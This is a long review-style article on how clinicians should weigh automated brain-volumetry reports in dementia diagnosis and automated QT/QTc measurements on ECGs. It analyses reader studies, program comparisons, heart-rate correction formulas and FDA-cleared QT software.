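By a rough calculation, coarse grading could account for up to about half of the gap between AUCs of 0.79 and 0.85. If a score follows bell curves of equal spread in the two groups and has an AUC of 0.85, sorting the patients into five well-chosen grades lowers the AUC to about 0.84, and sorting them into three lowers it to about 0.82. The Oslo neuroradiologists gave mostly low grades, averaging about 0.7 in subjective decline and 1.6 in dementia, so they may have used little more than three grades, although averaging the left and right sides added some half-grades.

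The scale also gave the readers a reason to disregard the NeuroQuant percentile. A Scheltens grade describes how the region looks, without adjustment for age or head size, whereas NeuroQuant adjusts for both. Under the scale's rules, a region that looks like grade 1 is still grade 1 even if its volume is at the 4th percentile. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that using a percentile to support this grade is controversial. Some of what looked like under-reliance on the software may have been correct use of the scale.

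Pooling two readers' grades may also have made the visual readings look less accurate. On 42 scans that both readers graded by eye, their agreement beyond chance was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. If one reader tended to give higher grades than the other, mixing their grades would lower the visual readings' AUC but not the software's. Age may have helped the visual readings. The patients with dementia were almost eight years older on average than those with subjective decline, and brains shrink with age, so a grade not adjusted for age could separate the groups partly by age.

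In patients over 65, the percentile raised the neuroradiologists' AUC from 0.68 to 0.79 (p = 0.022), close to the software's 0.84. In younger patients their AUC fell slightly, although the software did well there too. This difference is hard to explain if the readers generally refused to use the percentile. Persson and colleagues suggest that they turned to it more often in older patients, in whom shrinkage is common and neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small.

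Under-reliance probably still explains part of the gap, but the study cannot show how much. In a better test, the neuroradiologist would estimate how probable dementia is, given the patient's age, so that the percentile could fully affect the answer. Persson and colleagues conclude that a radiologist's assessment of the region adds no value when a measurement is available. That does not follow for ordinary practice, where the radiologist also has to notice when the software has outlined the hippocampus wrongly, a task the experiment did not test.

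### More disease found, more healthy people called ill

In another reader study, the report seems to have influenced readers too much. Tanabe, Lim and colleagues, in *Automated Volumetric Software in Dementia*, gave four neuroradiologists the scans of 60 people identified from electronic health records and a behavioural neurology clinic. Of these people, 22 had Alzheimer's disease, 17 had frontotemporal dementia and 21 were cognitively healthy. The neuroradiologists assessed the scans with and without a volume report, judging whether each showed normal ageing or disease and, if disease, which of the two.

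The report had no statistically significant effect on the overall share of correct diagnoses. The table shows the share of correct answers in each group.

| Group and question | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease: called diseased | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Alzheimer's disease: correct disease named | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Frontotemporal dementia: called diseased | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Frontotemporal dementia: correct disease named | 0.32 | 0.49 |
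| Healthy: called normal | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The neuroradiologists recognised more of the people with Alzheimer's disease but wrongly called 25% of the healthy people diseased, up from 11%. Tanabe and colleagues made these within-group comparisons post hoc, after the main analysis, and corrected for the number of comparisons. The comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result. With four readers and 21 healthy people, the rise from 11% to 25% amounts to about 12 of 84 readings. Tanabe and colleagues therefore say only that the report may have biased readers towards diagnosing neurodegeneration.

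A standard measure called d′ can show whether the readers became better at telling the groups apart or merely readier to call a scan abnormal. It is calculated as

d′ = z(share of ill people called ill) − z(share of healthy people called ill),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For Alzheimer's disease, d′ was −0.23 − (−1.23) = 1.00 without the report and 0.23 − (−0.67) = 0.90 with it. The readers' ability to separate these patients from healthy people had therefore hardly changed, and had certainly not improved. They had lowered the amount of evidence they needed before calling a scan abnormal.

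After adjustment, hippocampal volumes were smaller in both patient groups than in the healthy group. But some healthy people have low percentiles without any measurement error, so a low value alone does not establish disease. The more regions a report covers, the more likely a healthy person is to have at least one low value. If a program checked 18 regions independently and flagged values more than two standard deviations below the mean, about a third of healthy people would have at least one flag. The true share would be lower because regional volumes vary together, but still well above the 2% expected for a single region.

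### What the trade-off means in different clinics

Whether the report helped the neuroradiologists in Tanabe and colleagues' study depends on how many of their patients are ill. In the following calculation, 100 people have either Alzheimer's disease or no disease, and the neuroradiologists' rates stay the same.

| | 50 ill, without report | 50 ill, with report | 20 ill, without report | 20 ill, with report |
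|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people called ill | 20.5 | 29.5 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Healthy people called ill | 5.5 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 20.0 |
| Share of positive calls that are correct | 79% | 70% | 48% | 37% |

The report adds 9 true findings and 7 false ones when 50 people are ill, and about 4 true and 11 false when 20 are.

The report leaves the number of correct calls unchanged when it adds as many true findings as false ones. If p is the share of people who are ill, this happens when 0.18 × p = 0.14 × (1 − p), or p = 44%. Below that share, the report lowers overall accuracy. This calculation treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad. If a clinic considers a missed patient twice as bad, the threshold drops to 28%.

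The balance also depends on what happens after a positive result. A false positive costs money and causes weeks of worry if it leads to an amyloid test that comes back negative, but it could do lasting harm if it stays in the record as probable Alzheimer's disease. The rates may also differ in a memory clinic, where people without dementia often have depression, small strokes or other conditions that can affect the scan.

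### Two favourable studies

Pemberton, who led the 2021 review, also led a reader study that year, *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues, 2021). It tested a report that the team had developed itself. The report showed hippocampal percentiles and a "rose plot", a circular chart with each brain region's percentile in traffic-light colours. The scans came from 16 people with Alzheimer's disease, 14 with frontotemporal dementia and 15 controls, with a mean age of about 61. The reference diagnosis was based on clinical evaluation and markers in spinal fluid. The controls had gone to a specialist clinic with memory concerns, and doctors had judged them normal partly from imaging, so people with misleading scans may have been under-represented.

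Three consultant neuroradiologists, three registrars (doctors in specialist training) and three image analysts who were not clinicians each read every scan twice, once with the report and once without, in random order. They first decided whether brain volume was normal for the person's age.

| Readers | Sensitivity without → with report | Specificity without → with report | Accuracy without → with report |
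|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 69% → 80% | 76% → 80% | 71% → 80% |
| Registrars | 76% → 81% | 82% → 69% | 78% → 77% |
| Image analysts | 70% → 86% | 78% → 69% | 73% → 80% |
| All | 72% → 82% | 79% → 72% | 74% → 79% |

For all readers together, only the rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The fall in specificity could have been due to chance, but Tanabe and colleagues also saw sensitivity rise and specificity fall. Among the three groups, only the consultants had a significant rise in accuracy.

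Overall accuracy rose by five percentage points partly because two-thirds of the people in the sample were ill. In a group in which only 20% were ill, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would lower accuracy by about three points. This makes the two studies look less opposed, since in both, readers called more scans abnormal when they had a report, and most people in the sample were patients.

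The report's effect on readers' confidence is a further reason for caution. With the report, readers were more confident whether they were right or wrong, and Pemberton and colleagues found a specific increase in confidence for false-positive judgements. The readers also agreed more with one another. This is useful when the report is right, but readers will also agree if they all follow the same misleading percentile.

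*Artificial intelligence–based rapid brain volumetry substantially improves differential diagnosis in dementia* (Rudolph, Rueckel and colleagues, 2024) reported clearer gains. The study tested mdbrain, which reports the volumes of 18 brain regions and highlights values more than two standard deviations from the mean. Seven readers at a Munich hospital assessed scans of 17 people with Alzheimer's disease, 18 with frontotemporal dementia and 20 healthy controls from German research studies. The reference diagnosis was based on clinical examinations, cognitive tests, spinal fluid and imaging. For each scan, the reader divided five points among the three possible diagnoses, so a reader undecided between the two dementias could give two points to each and one to "healthy".

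With all seven readers' points combined, the AUC for Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.800 to 0.926. The gain was largest for the three residents (0.692 to 0.889), followed by the two general radiologists (0.794 to 0.902). The two neuroradiologists' rise, from 0.838 to 0.884, could have been due to chance, but they gave significantly fewer points to Alzheimer's disease in people who did not have it. Unlike in the other two studies, the readers gained sensitivity without making more false Alzheimer's diagnoses.

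The result for frontotemporal dementia was weaker. The combined AUC rose only slightly, from 0.871 to 0.885, although readers gave more points to the correct diagnosis. The neuroradiologists also gave more points to frontotemporal dementia in people without it (22 instead of 16), but the difference was not significant.

Several features of the study favoured the report. Every reader assessed the scans without it first and with it 30 to 60 days later, so practice may have contributed to the gain. One radiologist had selected the 55 cases from 161, excluding those with poor images, old strokes or more than mild white matter damage, and each scan had to pass mdbrain's own quality check. The study also averaged seven readers' opinions, which no clinic does. Individual readers' AUCs for Alzheimer's disease were lower, at 0.59–0.83 without the report and 0.78–0.89 with it. Three of the authors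 worked for mdbrain's maker, which gave the hospital a discount on the software. Even so, the inexperienced residents improved considerably, one of them from an AUC of 0.63 to 0.89, the highest of any reader.

### Quantib ND compared with visual scales

A more recent study compared software with radiologists in patients closer to those of an ordinary memory clinic. *MRI approach to the patient with suspected dementia* (Calloni, Diena and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 133 people who had come to a Milan hospital with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Two neuroradiologists, with two and ten years of experience, graded each scan on three visual scales and called it abnormal if any score passed its cut-off. The software, Quantib ND, treated volumes below the 5th percentile as abnormal. The reference was the final clinical diagnosis.

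| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologist, 2 years | 77% | 51% |
| Neuroradiologist, 10 years | 79% | 62% |
| Quantib ND | 56% | 74% |

Nobody read the scans with the software's help, so the study cannot show how a volume report affects a radiologist's judgement. It does show that the software's advantage in the Oslo study is not general. Sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, add up to 128 for the less experienced neuroradiologist, 130 for Quantib ND and 141 for the more experienced neuroradiologist, where chance would give 100. The software and the less experienced reader were about equally good at separating the groups and differed mainly in the threshold they applied. The Oslo study used AUC, which does not depend on a single threshold, but its neuroradiologists graded only one region.

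Calloni and colleagues' own figures undermine their proposal to use volumetry to rule out disease and so avoid unnecessary follow-up. The software missed 44% of the people with dementia. About 72% of the people in their analysis of small bleeds had dementia, and in such a group roughly three in five normal results would be wrong. The software's higher specificity makes an abnormal result more convincing than a normal one.

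### Why the results differ

The benefit of the report did not vary consistently with readers' experience. Senior readers gained most in Pemberton and colleagues' study and least in Rudolph and colleagues'. Persson and colleagues cite a further experiment, by Chagué and colleagues, in which maps derived from machine learning helped junior radiologists but not senior ones. In both Pemberton's and Rudolph's studies, the group that started lowest improved most, as one would expect if the report mainly helps readers who have room to improve. Pemberton and colleagues conclude that a reader needs experience to benefit fully from the numbers, but their consultants had the lowest accuracy of the three groups without the report and only drew level with the image analysts when they used it. With two or three readers in each group, one unusual reader can also determine the result.

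The share of ill people was similar in all four reader studies, between 64% and 72% of those compared, so it cannot explain why their results differ, though it matters when a hospital applies the results to its own patients. The kinds of patients studied probably explain more of the difference. Rudolph and colleagues removed scans with strokes or marked white matter damage, which could confuse both the software and the readers. Frontotemporal dementia also differs from Alzheimer's disease in that a reader has to recognise a pattern across several regions. Persson and colleagues mention earlier work by Vernooij and colleagues in which volumetry improved the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease but not of frontotemporal dementia.

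The reports and the readers' tasks also differed. The Oslo neuroradiologists received a single percentile and graded visible shrinkage. Rudolph and colleagues' readers received 18 regions with abnormal values marked and divided points among diagnoses, so the numbers could affect their answers directly. A table of regions is more useful than one hippocampal percentile for distinguishing two dementias. However, a healthy person is more likely to have an abnormal value when more regions are measured, so a report designed to help readers choose between diseases may be less suitable for deciding whether there is any disease.

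None of these experiments reproduces a diagnosis in a clinic. The readers did not have the patients' medical histories or memory test results, and in Oslo, London and Munich the researchers withheld them deliberately. A report that helps someone who sees only a scan may add little for a doctor who knows that the patient has been getting lost on familiar streets. The experiments also do not show how readers respond to a plainly wrong number, which researchers have studied by planting errors in other kinds of software.

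### Advice from specialists

Neuroradiologists are usually advised to use commercial volumetry critically and include it in a structured report. The diagnosis should combine MRI with the patient's symptoms, spinal fluid or blood tests and, where needed, nuclear imaging. This fits the evidence from Oslo, where the cause of dementia could not be reliably identified from either the neuroradiologists' readings or the brain-volume percentile.

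*From research to clinical practice* (Camaradou, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed guidelines for AI tools in memory clinics, covering their goals, use and challenges. Sixteen experts from clinics, universities and industry developed the guidelines through three rounds of a Delphi process, in which a panel works towards agreement through repeated questionnaires. Camaradou and colleagues regard the previous lack of agreement on design and implementation as a key reason why few clinics had adopted such tools.

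*EIBALL-ESNR Biomarker Inventory for Dementia* (Castellano, Calloni and colleagues, 2025) presents a table of imaging markers compiled on behalf of committees of two European radiology societies. The table still includes visual scales, such as one that grades shrinkage of the whole cortex from 0 to 3. For each marker, it gives the scan required, the accuracy or the agreement between readers, the level of evidence and the limitations. A hospital could ask a software vendor for the same information about each volume in the software's report.

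After checking the outline, the 74-year-old woman's radiologist should also consider how likely dementia was before the scan. If her hippocampus is at the 4th percentile, a woman who can no longer manage her medicines is more likely to have dementia than one who occasionally forgets a name.

The harder case is a hippocampus that looks normal to the radiologist but measures small. *Association between automated brain volumetry and visual classification of hippocampal atrophy* describes patients with such disagreements as poorly characterised, and examines the disagreements in 677 research scans that two neuroradiologists had graded. In this situation, the Oslo results favour the measurement, while the Milan results favour an experienced radiologist's judgement. A radiologist who cannot find an error in the outline of the hippocampus should therefore report both the measurement and the disagreement.

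## The QT interval: how ECG software measures it and how far it errs

The 74-year-old woman's doctor has a second number to judge, the QTc of 480 milliseconds (ms) on her ECG. The QT interval is the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. The start of the QRS complex is fairly easy to find, but the end of the T wave has no exact medical definition, and each maker of ECG software has its own rule for it.

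A normal heartbeat produces three main waves on an ECG. The small P wave comes first, as the upper chambers activate. The QRS complex follows as the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, activate, and the T wave appears as they recover.

Slow recovery lengthens the QT interval and is dangerous because different parts of the ventricular wall may then recover at different times. An electrical impulse can circle back into tissue that has already recovered and set off torsades de pointes, a fast rhythm that can kill. Many drugs slow recovery, so companies test new medicines for this effect. FDA guidance singles out QTc values above 480 and 500 ms in such tests, and rises of more than 30 and 60 ms from a patient's starting value, according to a 2009 statement by three American cardiology bodies, *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*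 (Rautaharju, Surawicz and colleagues).

Even a correctly measured QT interval is an imperfect guide to arrhythmia risk. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) explains that drugs which block only one potassium current lengthen recovery and make it more uneven. Drugs that also block sodium or calcium currents can lengthen the QT interval while suppressing the conditions for an arrhythmia. Much of the difference appears in the shape of the T wave, so two patients with a QTc of 480 ms can face different risks.

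### From tracing to interval

A standard ECG records ten seconds of the heart's activity in 12 leads, each showing it from a different direction. *Comparison of automated interval measurements by widely used algorithms in digital electrocardiographs* (Kligfield, Badilini and colleagues, 2018) gives the makers' descriptions of seven programs. The programs differ in detail but follow broadly the same steps.

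The software first filters the signal, because breathing makes the baseline drift slowly, muscles add fast noise, and mains electricity adds a regular hum. A band-pass filter removes frequencies above and below the range of the heart's waves. It has to be mild at low frequencies, because the T wave is slow and a strong filter would distort it.

Next the software finds the heartbeats. The QRS complex is the steepest part of the tracing, so the software can detect it from how quickly the voltage changes. The tallest point of the complex is usually the R peak, and the time from one R peak to the next is the RR interval, which gives the heart rate.

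The program then builds one representative beat. It sorts the beats by shape, leaves out extra beats that started in the wrong part of the heart, and aligns and averages the rest. Averaging divides random noise by the square root of the number of beats, so ten beats cut it to about a third. The manufacturers GE Healthcare and Mortara use variants of a median instead of a plain average, which limits the effect of a single distorted beat.

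On this representative beat the software marks the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave. Because the waves can start and end at slightly different times in different leads, it also has to combine the leads. GE's program adds up the absolute voltages of the independent leads and looks for the two points in the sum. The programs from Schiller and from Erasmus University in Rotterdam reconstruct the heart's signal in three dimensions and calculate how fast it is changing:

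speed = √(dX² + dY² + dZ²),

where dX, dY and dZ are the rates of change in the three directions. Schiller's program places the end of the T wave where this speed settles at a minimum. Philips' program instead marks every lead separately and takes the earliest start and the latest end, with checks against outliers.

A QT interval measured from the earliest QRS start in any lead to the latest T-wave end in any lead can be longer than the QT interval in any single lead. Suppose the QRS complex starts at 200 ms in one lead and 210 ms in another, and the T wave ends at 590 ms in the first and 604 ms in the second. The leads have QT intervals of 390 and 394 ms, but the interval measured across both is 404 ms.

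Some newer systems use a neural network to mark the waves. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes one that labels each short stretch of the signal as P wave, QRS complex, T wave or flat line, much as segmentation software labels the voxels of a brain scan. The system then uses these labels to find where each wave begins and ends.

### Where the T wave ends

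The T wave usually fades into the baseline with no sharp endpoint. It may be flat, notched or upside down, and a small U wave sometimes follows and merges with it. The review *QT Interval Dispersion 36 Years On* (2026) cites a comparison in which human observers differed by 30.6 ms on the end of the T wave but only 6.5 ms on the start of the QRS complex. Nineteen automated systems differed by roughly 30 and 6 ms. ECG machines commonly take a sample every 2 ms, so the recording's resolution does not limit the measurement.

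Manufacturers use different rules to find the end of the T wave. The program from AMPS, a New York company, marks the end where the slope has fallen to a fixed percentage of its steepest value. Philips' program draws a straight line from the peak of the T wave to a point beyond its end, and marks the end where the tracing is farthest from that line. Mortara's program uses a slope limit that rises with the height of the T wave, to avoid marking the end too early on small waves or too late on tall ones.

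Doctors who measure by hand often use the tangent method. They find the steepest part of the T wave's final slope, extend it as a straight line, and take the point where the line crosses the baseline as the end of the wave. As a formula,

end of T = time of steepest slope + height at that time / steepness.

In an invented example, a bell-shaped T wave peaks 310 ms after the start of the QRS complex and falls most steeply at 350 ms. At that point it is 0.18 millivolts above the baseline and falling by 0.0045 millivolts per millisecond. The tangent at that point reaches the baseline 0.18/0.0045 = 40 ms later, so the QT interval is 390 ms.

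At 390 ms, this wave still has about 14% of its peak height. Marking the end of the wave where 5% of the height remains would give a QT interval of 408 ms on the same beat, which is 18 ms longer. Rautaharju and colleagues warn that the tangent method might underestimate the QT interval for this reason. But the steepest slope is easier to identify than the point where a fading curve becomes flat, and the tangent method leaves out most of a U wave.

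### Correcting for heart rate

The QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors convert it to the value they would expect at 60 beats a minute, when the RR interval is one second. The two best-known formulas both date from 1920:

Bazett: QTc = QT / √RR

Fridericia: QTc = QT / ∛RR

Both formulas use the RR interval in seconds, which at 100 beats a minute is 60/100 = 0.6. Bazett's formula divides the QT interval by the square root of RR (0.775) and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root (0.843), so a QT interval of 400 ms becomes 516 ms by Bazett's and 474 ms by Fridericia's. Doctors commonly treat 500 ms as a warning threshold, for instance when deciding whether to stop a drug, and this heartbeat exceeds it only by Bazett's formula.

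| Heart rate (beats a minute) | QT (ms) | QTc by Bazett (ms) | QTc by Fridericia (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 365 | 376 |
| 60 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 80 | 400 | 462 | 440 |
| 100 | 400 | 516 | 474 |

Bazett derived his formula from only 39 young people. According to Rautaharju and colleagues, QTc calculated with his formula still tends to rise with heart rate, so people with fast heart rates appear to have a long QT when they may not. Fridericia's formula errs in the opposite direction. Rautaharju and colleagues recommend using formulas based on linear regression instead and naming the method in ECG reports. Bazett's formula has nevertheless remained the default in GE's widely used MUSE software.

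If the 74-year-old woman's heart was beating 90 times a minute and her machine used Bazett's formula, her QTc of 480 ms came from an uncorrected QT interval of 392 ms. Fridericia's formula would give a QTc of 449 ms for the same interval. Rautaharju and colleagues set the limit for a prolonged QT at 460 ms in women, so the choice of formula alone could determine whether her result is abnormal.

Correction also magnifies measurement errors at fast heart rates. If the software places the end of the T wave 20 ms too late at 100 beats a minute, the error in QTc is 26 ms by Bazett's formula and 24 ms by Fridericia's. In atrial fibrillation the RR interval changes from beat to beat, and Rautaharju and colleagues advise against correcting the QT interval when that variation is large.

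When a fault in the heart's electrical conduction slows activation of the ventricles, the QRS complex widens and the QT interval lengthens, even if the ventricles recover normally. Some doctors subtract the extra QRS time, but ECG machines often do not.

### Seven programs on the same 800 ECGs

Kligfield and colleagues ran all seven programs on the same recordings to test how much the makers' rules matter. They used 200 ECGs from each of four groups: healthy people, healthy people who had taken moxifloxacin (an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval), people with long QT syndrome type 1, and people with long QT syndrome type 2 (both inherited disorders). The table shows the mean QT interval in milliseconds, uncorrected for heart rate.

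| Program | Healthy | Moxifloxacin | Long QT type 1 | Long QT type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPS | 397 | 408 | 434 | 454 |
| GE | 403 | 415 | 442 | 457 |
| Glasgow | 408 | 419 | 444 | 460 |
| MEANS (Rotterdam) | 408 | 418 | 441 | 453 |
| Mortara | 400 | 412 | 433 | 448 |
| Philips | 406 | 418 | 444 | 459 |
| Schiller | 406 | 417 | 438 | 451 |

Every program ranked the four groups in the same order. The largest difference between two programs' means was 11.3 ms in healthy people, 10.2 ms with moxifloxacin, and 10.5 and 12.8 ms in the two long QT groups. Kligfield and colleagues consider differences of this size unlikely to matter for a single measurement.

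Differences between programs can matter when a doctor compares two ECGs. With each program, the moxifloxacin group's mean was 10 to 12 ms longer than the healthy group's, about the same as the largest difference between programs. If a hospital had measured the healthy group with the Glasgow program and the moxifloxacin group with AMPS, both means would have been 408 ms and the drug would have seemed to have no effect on the interval. If it had swapped the programs, the apparent effect would have been 22 ms, about twice the difference measured with any single program. As with brain volumes, a clinic should use the same software when it follows a patient over time.

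The programs also disagreed more about individuals than their averages suggest. Kligfield and colleagues compared every pair of programs on every ECG. The mean difference was 9.9 ms in type 1 and 12.6 ms in type 2, with standard deviations of 15.3 and 17.2 ms. Both means were higher than in people without the syndrome. Standard deviations larger than the means imply that most pairs agreed closely and a few disagreed badly. People with these disorders often have notched or flat T waves, whose end is hard to locate, so the programs disagree most about the patients who most need an accurate measurement.

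The programs could disagree more than this on ordinary patients, because the groups had average ages of 29 to 35 and one of the researchers had removed recordings with excessive noise. The programs' measurements had moved closer together since a 2014 comparison of four of them, in which the largest difference between means in long QT patients was 18 ms. Two of the four makers had since changed their software.

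Agreement between programs does not show that they are right. The study deliberately included no human reference measurement, mainly because the competing manufacturers taking part would have been reluctant to join a study that ranked their products by accuracy.

### Automated values against a doctor's

*Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement* (Alqarawi and Allwaim, 2024) compared automated and manual measurements of 567 consecutive ECGs from a hospital in Riyadh. GE's software had measured each ECG, and a trained physician measured them again with the tangent method. Both sets of QTc values used Bazett's formula. The mean QTc was 440 ms by software and 417 ms by hand. The researchers classed a QTc as long if it was at least 470 ms in men or 480 ms in women.

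| | Long by hand | Not long by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long by machine | 25 | 53 | 78 |
| Not long by machine | 4 | 485 | 489 |
| Total | 29 | 538 | 567 |

The negative predictive value was 485/489, or 99%, so a doctor in this hospital could usually accept a normal automated QTc without measuring again. The positive predictive value was only 25/78, or 32%, so about two in three long values were false alarms. A doctor who stopped a useful drug because of a long automated value alone would usually have done so without good reason.

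These results support checking every long value by hand and few of the normal ones. Checking only the long values would have taken 78 manual measurements instead of 567 and removed all 53 false alarms, but it would have missed four long QTs, 14% of the total. None of the four was above 500 ms by hand, and two had automated values of 475 and 477 ms, so a slightly lower threshold for checking would have caught those two. Alqarawi and Allwaim add that a doctor who has strong reasons to suspect a long QT should measure by hand even when the machine reports a normal value.

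Only about 5% of these patients had a long QT. On a ward where 30% did, the same sensitivity (86%) and specificity (90%) would give a positive predictive value of 79% and a negative predictive value of 94%, so about one normal result in 16 would be wrong. Checking normal results is therefore more worthwhile among patients on several QT-prolonging drugs than in a general clinic.

The reason the machine's values were longer is less clear. The article gives the average overestimate of QTc as 32 ms in some places, although the two means differ by 23 ms. It attributes about half of the 32 ms to the QT measurement itself, which was 18 ms longer by machine, and the rest to heart-rate correction and related adjustments. But at the average heart rate of 83 beats a minute, Bazett's formula turns an 18 ms difference in QT into a 21 ms difference in QTc. If 23 ms is the right figure, nearly all of the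 difference arose because the machine marked the end of the T wave later.

The comments that the machine printed beside the number did not help to identify false alarms. In about three-quarters of the long-QT recordings whose comments Alqarawi and Allwaim checked, the comment did not mention a prolonged QT. False alarms were about as common whether or not the comment mentioned it.

In *QTcNet*, Plagwitz, Doldi and colleagues (2025) compared GE's MUSE software with a cardiology expert on 210 ECGs from a hospital in Münster, Germany. They found a similar bias, with the software's values 13 ms too long on average. Its mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, was 23.4 ms, and 7.1% of the values were wrong by more than 50 ms. Errors grew with heart rate.

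Both studies tested GE's software. Other makers' programs may give different results, but not necessarily ones closer to a doctor's reading. In Kligfield and colleagues' healthy group, four of the six other programs gave longer QT intervals than GE's.

### How good is the doctor's measurement?

The 30.6 ms difference between observers on the end of the T wave is larger than the average gap between machine and physician in Riyadh. Such random disagreement cannot produce a consistent offset over 567 ECGs, but it can put an individual patient on the wrong side of a cut-off. In some of the 53 false alarms, the physician's value may have been too short.

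Software can agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. *On-device Computation of Single-lead ECG Parameters for Real-time Remote Cardiac Health Assessment* (2025) compared a program called FeatureDB with two doctors on single-lead recordings. The program's QTc values had a correlation of 0.89 with one doctor's and 0.92 with the other's, and the two doctors' values had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. But a constant offset doesn't change a correlation, so these figures would be the same if one of the three always measured 20 ms too long.

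High agreement between readers does not guarantee a correct value. In *QTc measurement using Apple Watch electrocardiogram in congenital long QT syndrome*, a study of 101 patients, reliability between readers was above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the QTc from the watch's single-lead tracing, which lacks some of the information in a 12-lead ECG, differed from the 12-lead value by 21 ms on average, and only about 45% of the measurements were close enough to meet the researchers' standard.

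The size of the machine's "error" also depends on which manual method the doctor uses. Plagwitz and colleagues cite Neumann and colleagues, who found that automated values were longer than those from the tangent method but not longer than those from a threshold method, which marks where the T wave returns to the baseline. Part of the bias in Riyadh and Münster therefore probably comes from defining the end of the T wave differently. For the invented T wave above, the two definitions gave QT intervals 18 ms apart.

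Alqarawi and Allwaim point out that many clinical studies of QTc used the tangent method, so decisions based on those studies should use a similar measurement. The bias still matters because a doctor who applies the studies' cut-offs to a longer automated value will find too many abnormal results. Rautaharju and colleagues raise a similar problem with the accepted normal values, which came from older machines that recorded one lead at a time and may not suit software that combines all the leads.

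For the 74-year-old woman, subtracting the average difference found in Riyadh would reduce 480 ms to 457 ms, just under the limit for women. But the average is a poor guide to the error on any one ECG. Her doctor needs to look at the tracing and measure the QT interval, which Rautaharju and colleagues call essential whenever a computer reports a long QT. Their statement noted that most machines did not routinely display the points they had measured between, which makes the software's mistakes harder to see and may encourage clinicians to rely on the printed number.

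### Smaller errors, and warnings about doubtful values

Plagwitz and colleagues developed QTcNet, a neural network that estimates QTc directly from the tracing without marking the waves first. They trained it on 120,300 ECGs, half from their own hospital and half from a hospital in Boston, using QTc values from existing software. Before training, they subtracted 15 ms from their own hospital's values to remove the known bias.

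On the 210 Münster ECGs, QTcNet's mean absolute error was 13.9 ms, compared with 23.4 ms for the GE software. QTcNet was off by more than 50 ms on 3.8% of the ECGs (about 8), and the GE software on 7.1% (about 15). The network was more accurate than the values it was trained on, probably because many errors in those values were random and cancelled out over thousands of examples.

The comparison somewhat favors QTcNet. The 15 ms correction appears to come from the expert's readings of the same 210 ECGs, an advantage the GE software lacked. Subtracting 15 ms from the GE values as well reduces their error to 18.1 ms, so QTcNet's error is smaller by about 4 ms instead of 9. QTcNet is a research tool that no regulator has approved.

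QTcNet still makes some large errors. When it cannot interpret a tracing, it tends to return a value near 450 ms, the average in its training data, because that keeps the expected error small. A doctor would see an unremarkable number and have no reason to doubt it. Plagwitz and colleagues suggest that the system could prompt a clinician to check when QTcNet reports about 450 ms and another program reports a very different value, but they have not tested this.

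In *A QT Interval Inaccuracy Index for Highly Automated TQT Studies*, Diaw, Papelier and colleagues tested a warning system for trials that examine whether a drug lengthens the QT interval. Several neural networks measured each ECG. A second program then used the differences between their measurements, their confidence scores and features of the tracing to estimate the probability that the measurement was inaccurate. The index is this probability averaged over the 12 leads.

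With a threshold of 0.5, the index marked 44% of the automated measurements in a separate database as inaccurate. When the researchers corrected only those, the estimated effect of four drugs on QTc differed from the fully manual result by 2.9 ms on average. Without correction the difference was 23.2 ms, about twice the effect of moxifloxacin in Kligfield and colleagues' study. Diaw and colleagues note that the index would need retraining if the networks it was built for improved.

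### AliveCor QT Service and SafeBeat Rx

Two FDA-cleared products show what a buyer can learn about accuracy in practice. Both take an ECG recorded by another device and return measurements to a health professional. Innolitics, which publishes searchable copies of FDA clearance files, reproduces the summaries that the two companies submitted.

| | AliveCor QT Service | SafeBeat Rx App |
|---|---|---|
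| Clearance | April 2022 | February 2026 |
| Input | First 30 seconds of an ECG from AliveCor's portable six-lead devices | Digital ECG with 12 leads or a reduced set |
| Output | QT interval, and QTc by Bazett and Fridericia | QT, QTc, QRS duration, heart rate and RR interval |
| Patients | Adults with a normal heart rhythm on the recording | Adults |
| Other limits | No continuous monitoring or alarms | No continuous monitoring or alarms; no rhythm diagnosis; not validated for lead I alone |
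| Accuracy in the summary | Mean difference within 20 ms, standard deviation within 25 ms | "Excellent agreement" with cardiologists |

AliveCor's software filters the recording, builds a representative beat and passes it to a neural network, which the company trained on more than 750,000 ECGs from over 250,000 patients. The service gives a QT interval only if a separate AliveCor program first classifies the rhythm as normal. This restriction avoids the worst problems of heart-rate correction but excludes patients with atrial fibrillation, some of whom take drugs that lengthen the QT interval.

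The device has no chest electrodes, but according to Rautaharju and colleagues, the longest QT interval usually appears in chest lead V2 or V3. AliveCor compared its measurements with experts' measurements on full 12-lead ECGs, which is the right test for this weakness. But the summary gives only the limits the service had to meet, not the results of the comparison. If errors followed a normal distribution, a program that only just met both limits would be wrong by more than 50 ms in about 12% of patients. The actual service may be much more accurate.

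Innolitics' *SafeBeat Rx App* (2026) gives even less information about accuracy, with no average error, spread of errors or share of large errors. The validation compared the app's QT measurements with those of board-certified cardiologists and with a standard set of 100 ECGs, and included difficult cases such as T waves merged with U waves. The mean age in the validation data was 40.9, so a hospital could not tell how well the app performs in a 74-year-old.

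The app presents its measurements as provisional, for a professional to edit, approve or reject, and according to its label they are not intended as the sole means of diagnosis. To correct an error in the QT interval, the professional has to see where the software placed the end of the T wave. The app locates this point, but the only marks the label lists as shown on the tracing are the start and end of the QRS complex and the R peak. If the screen does not also show the end of the T wave, the professional must find it without the software's help.

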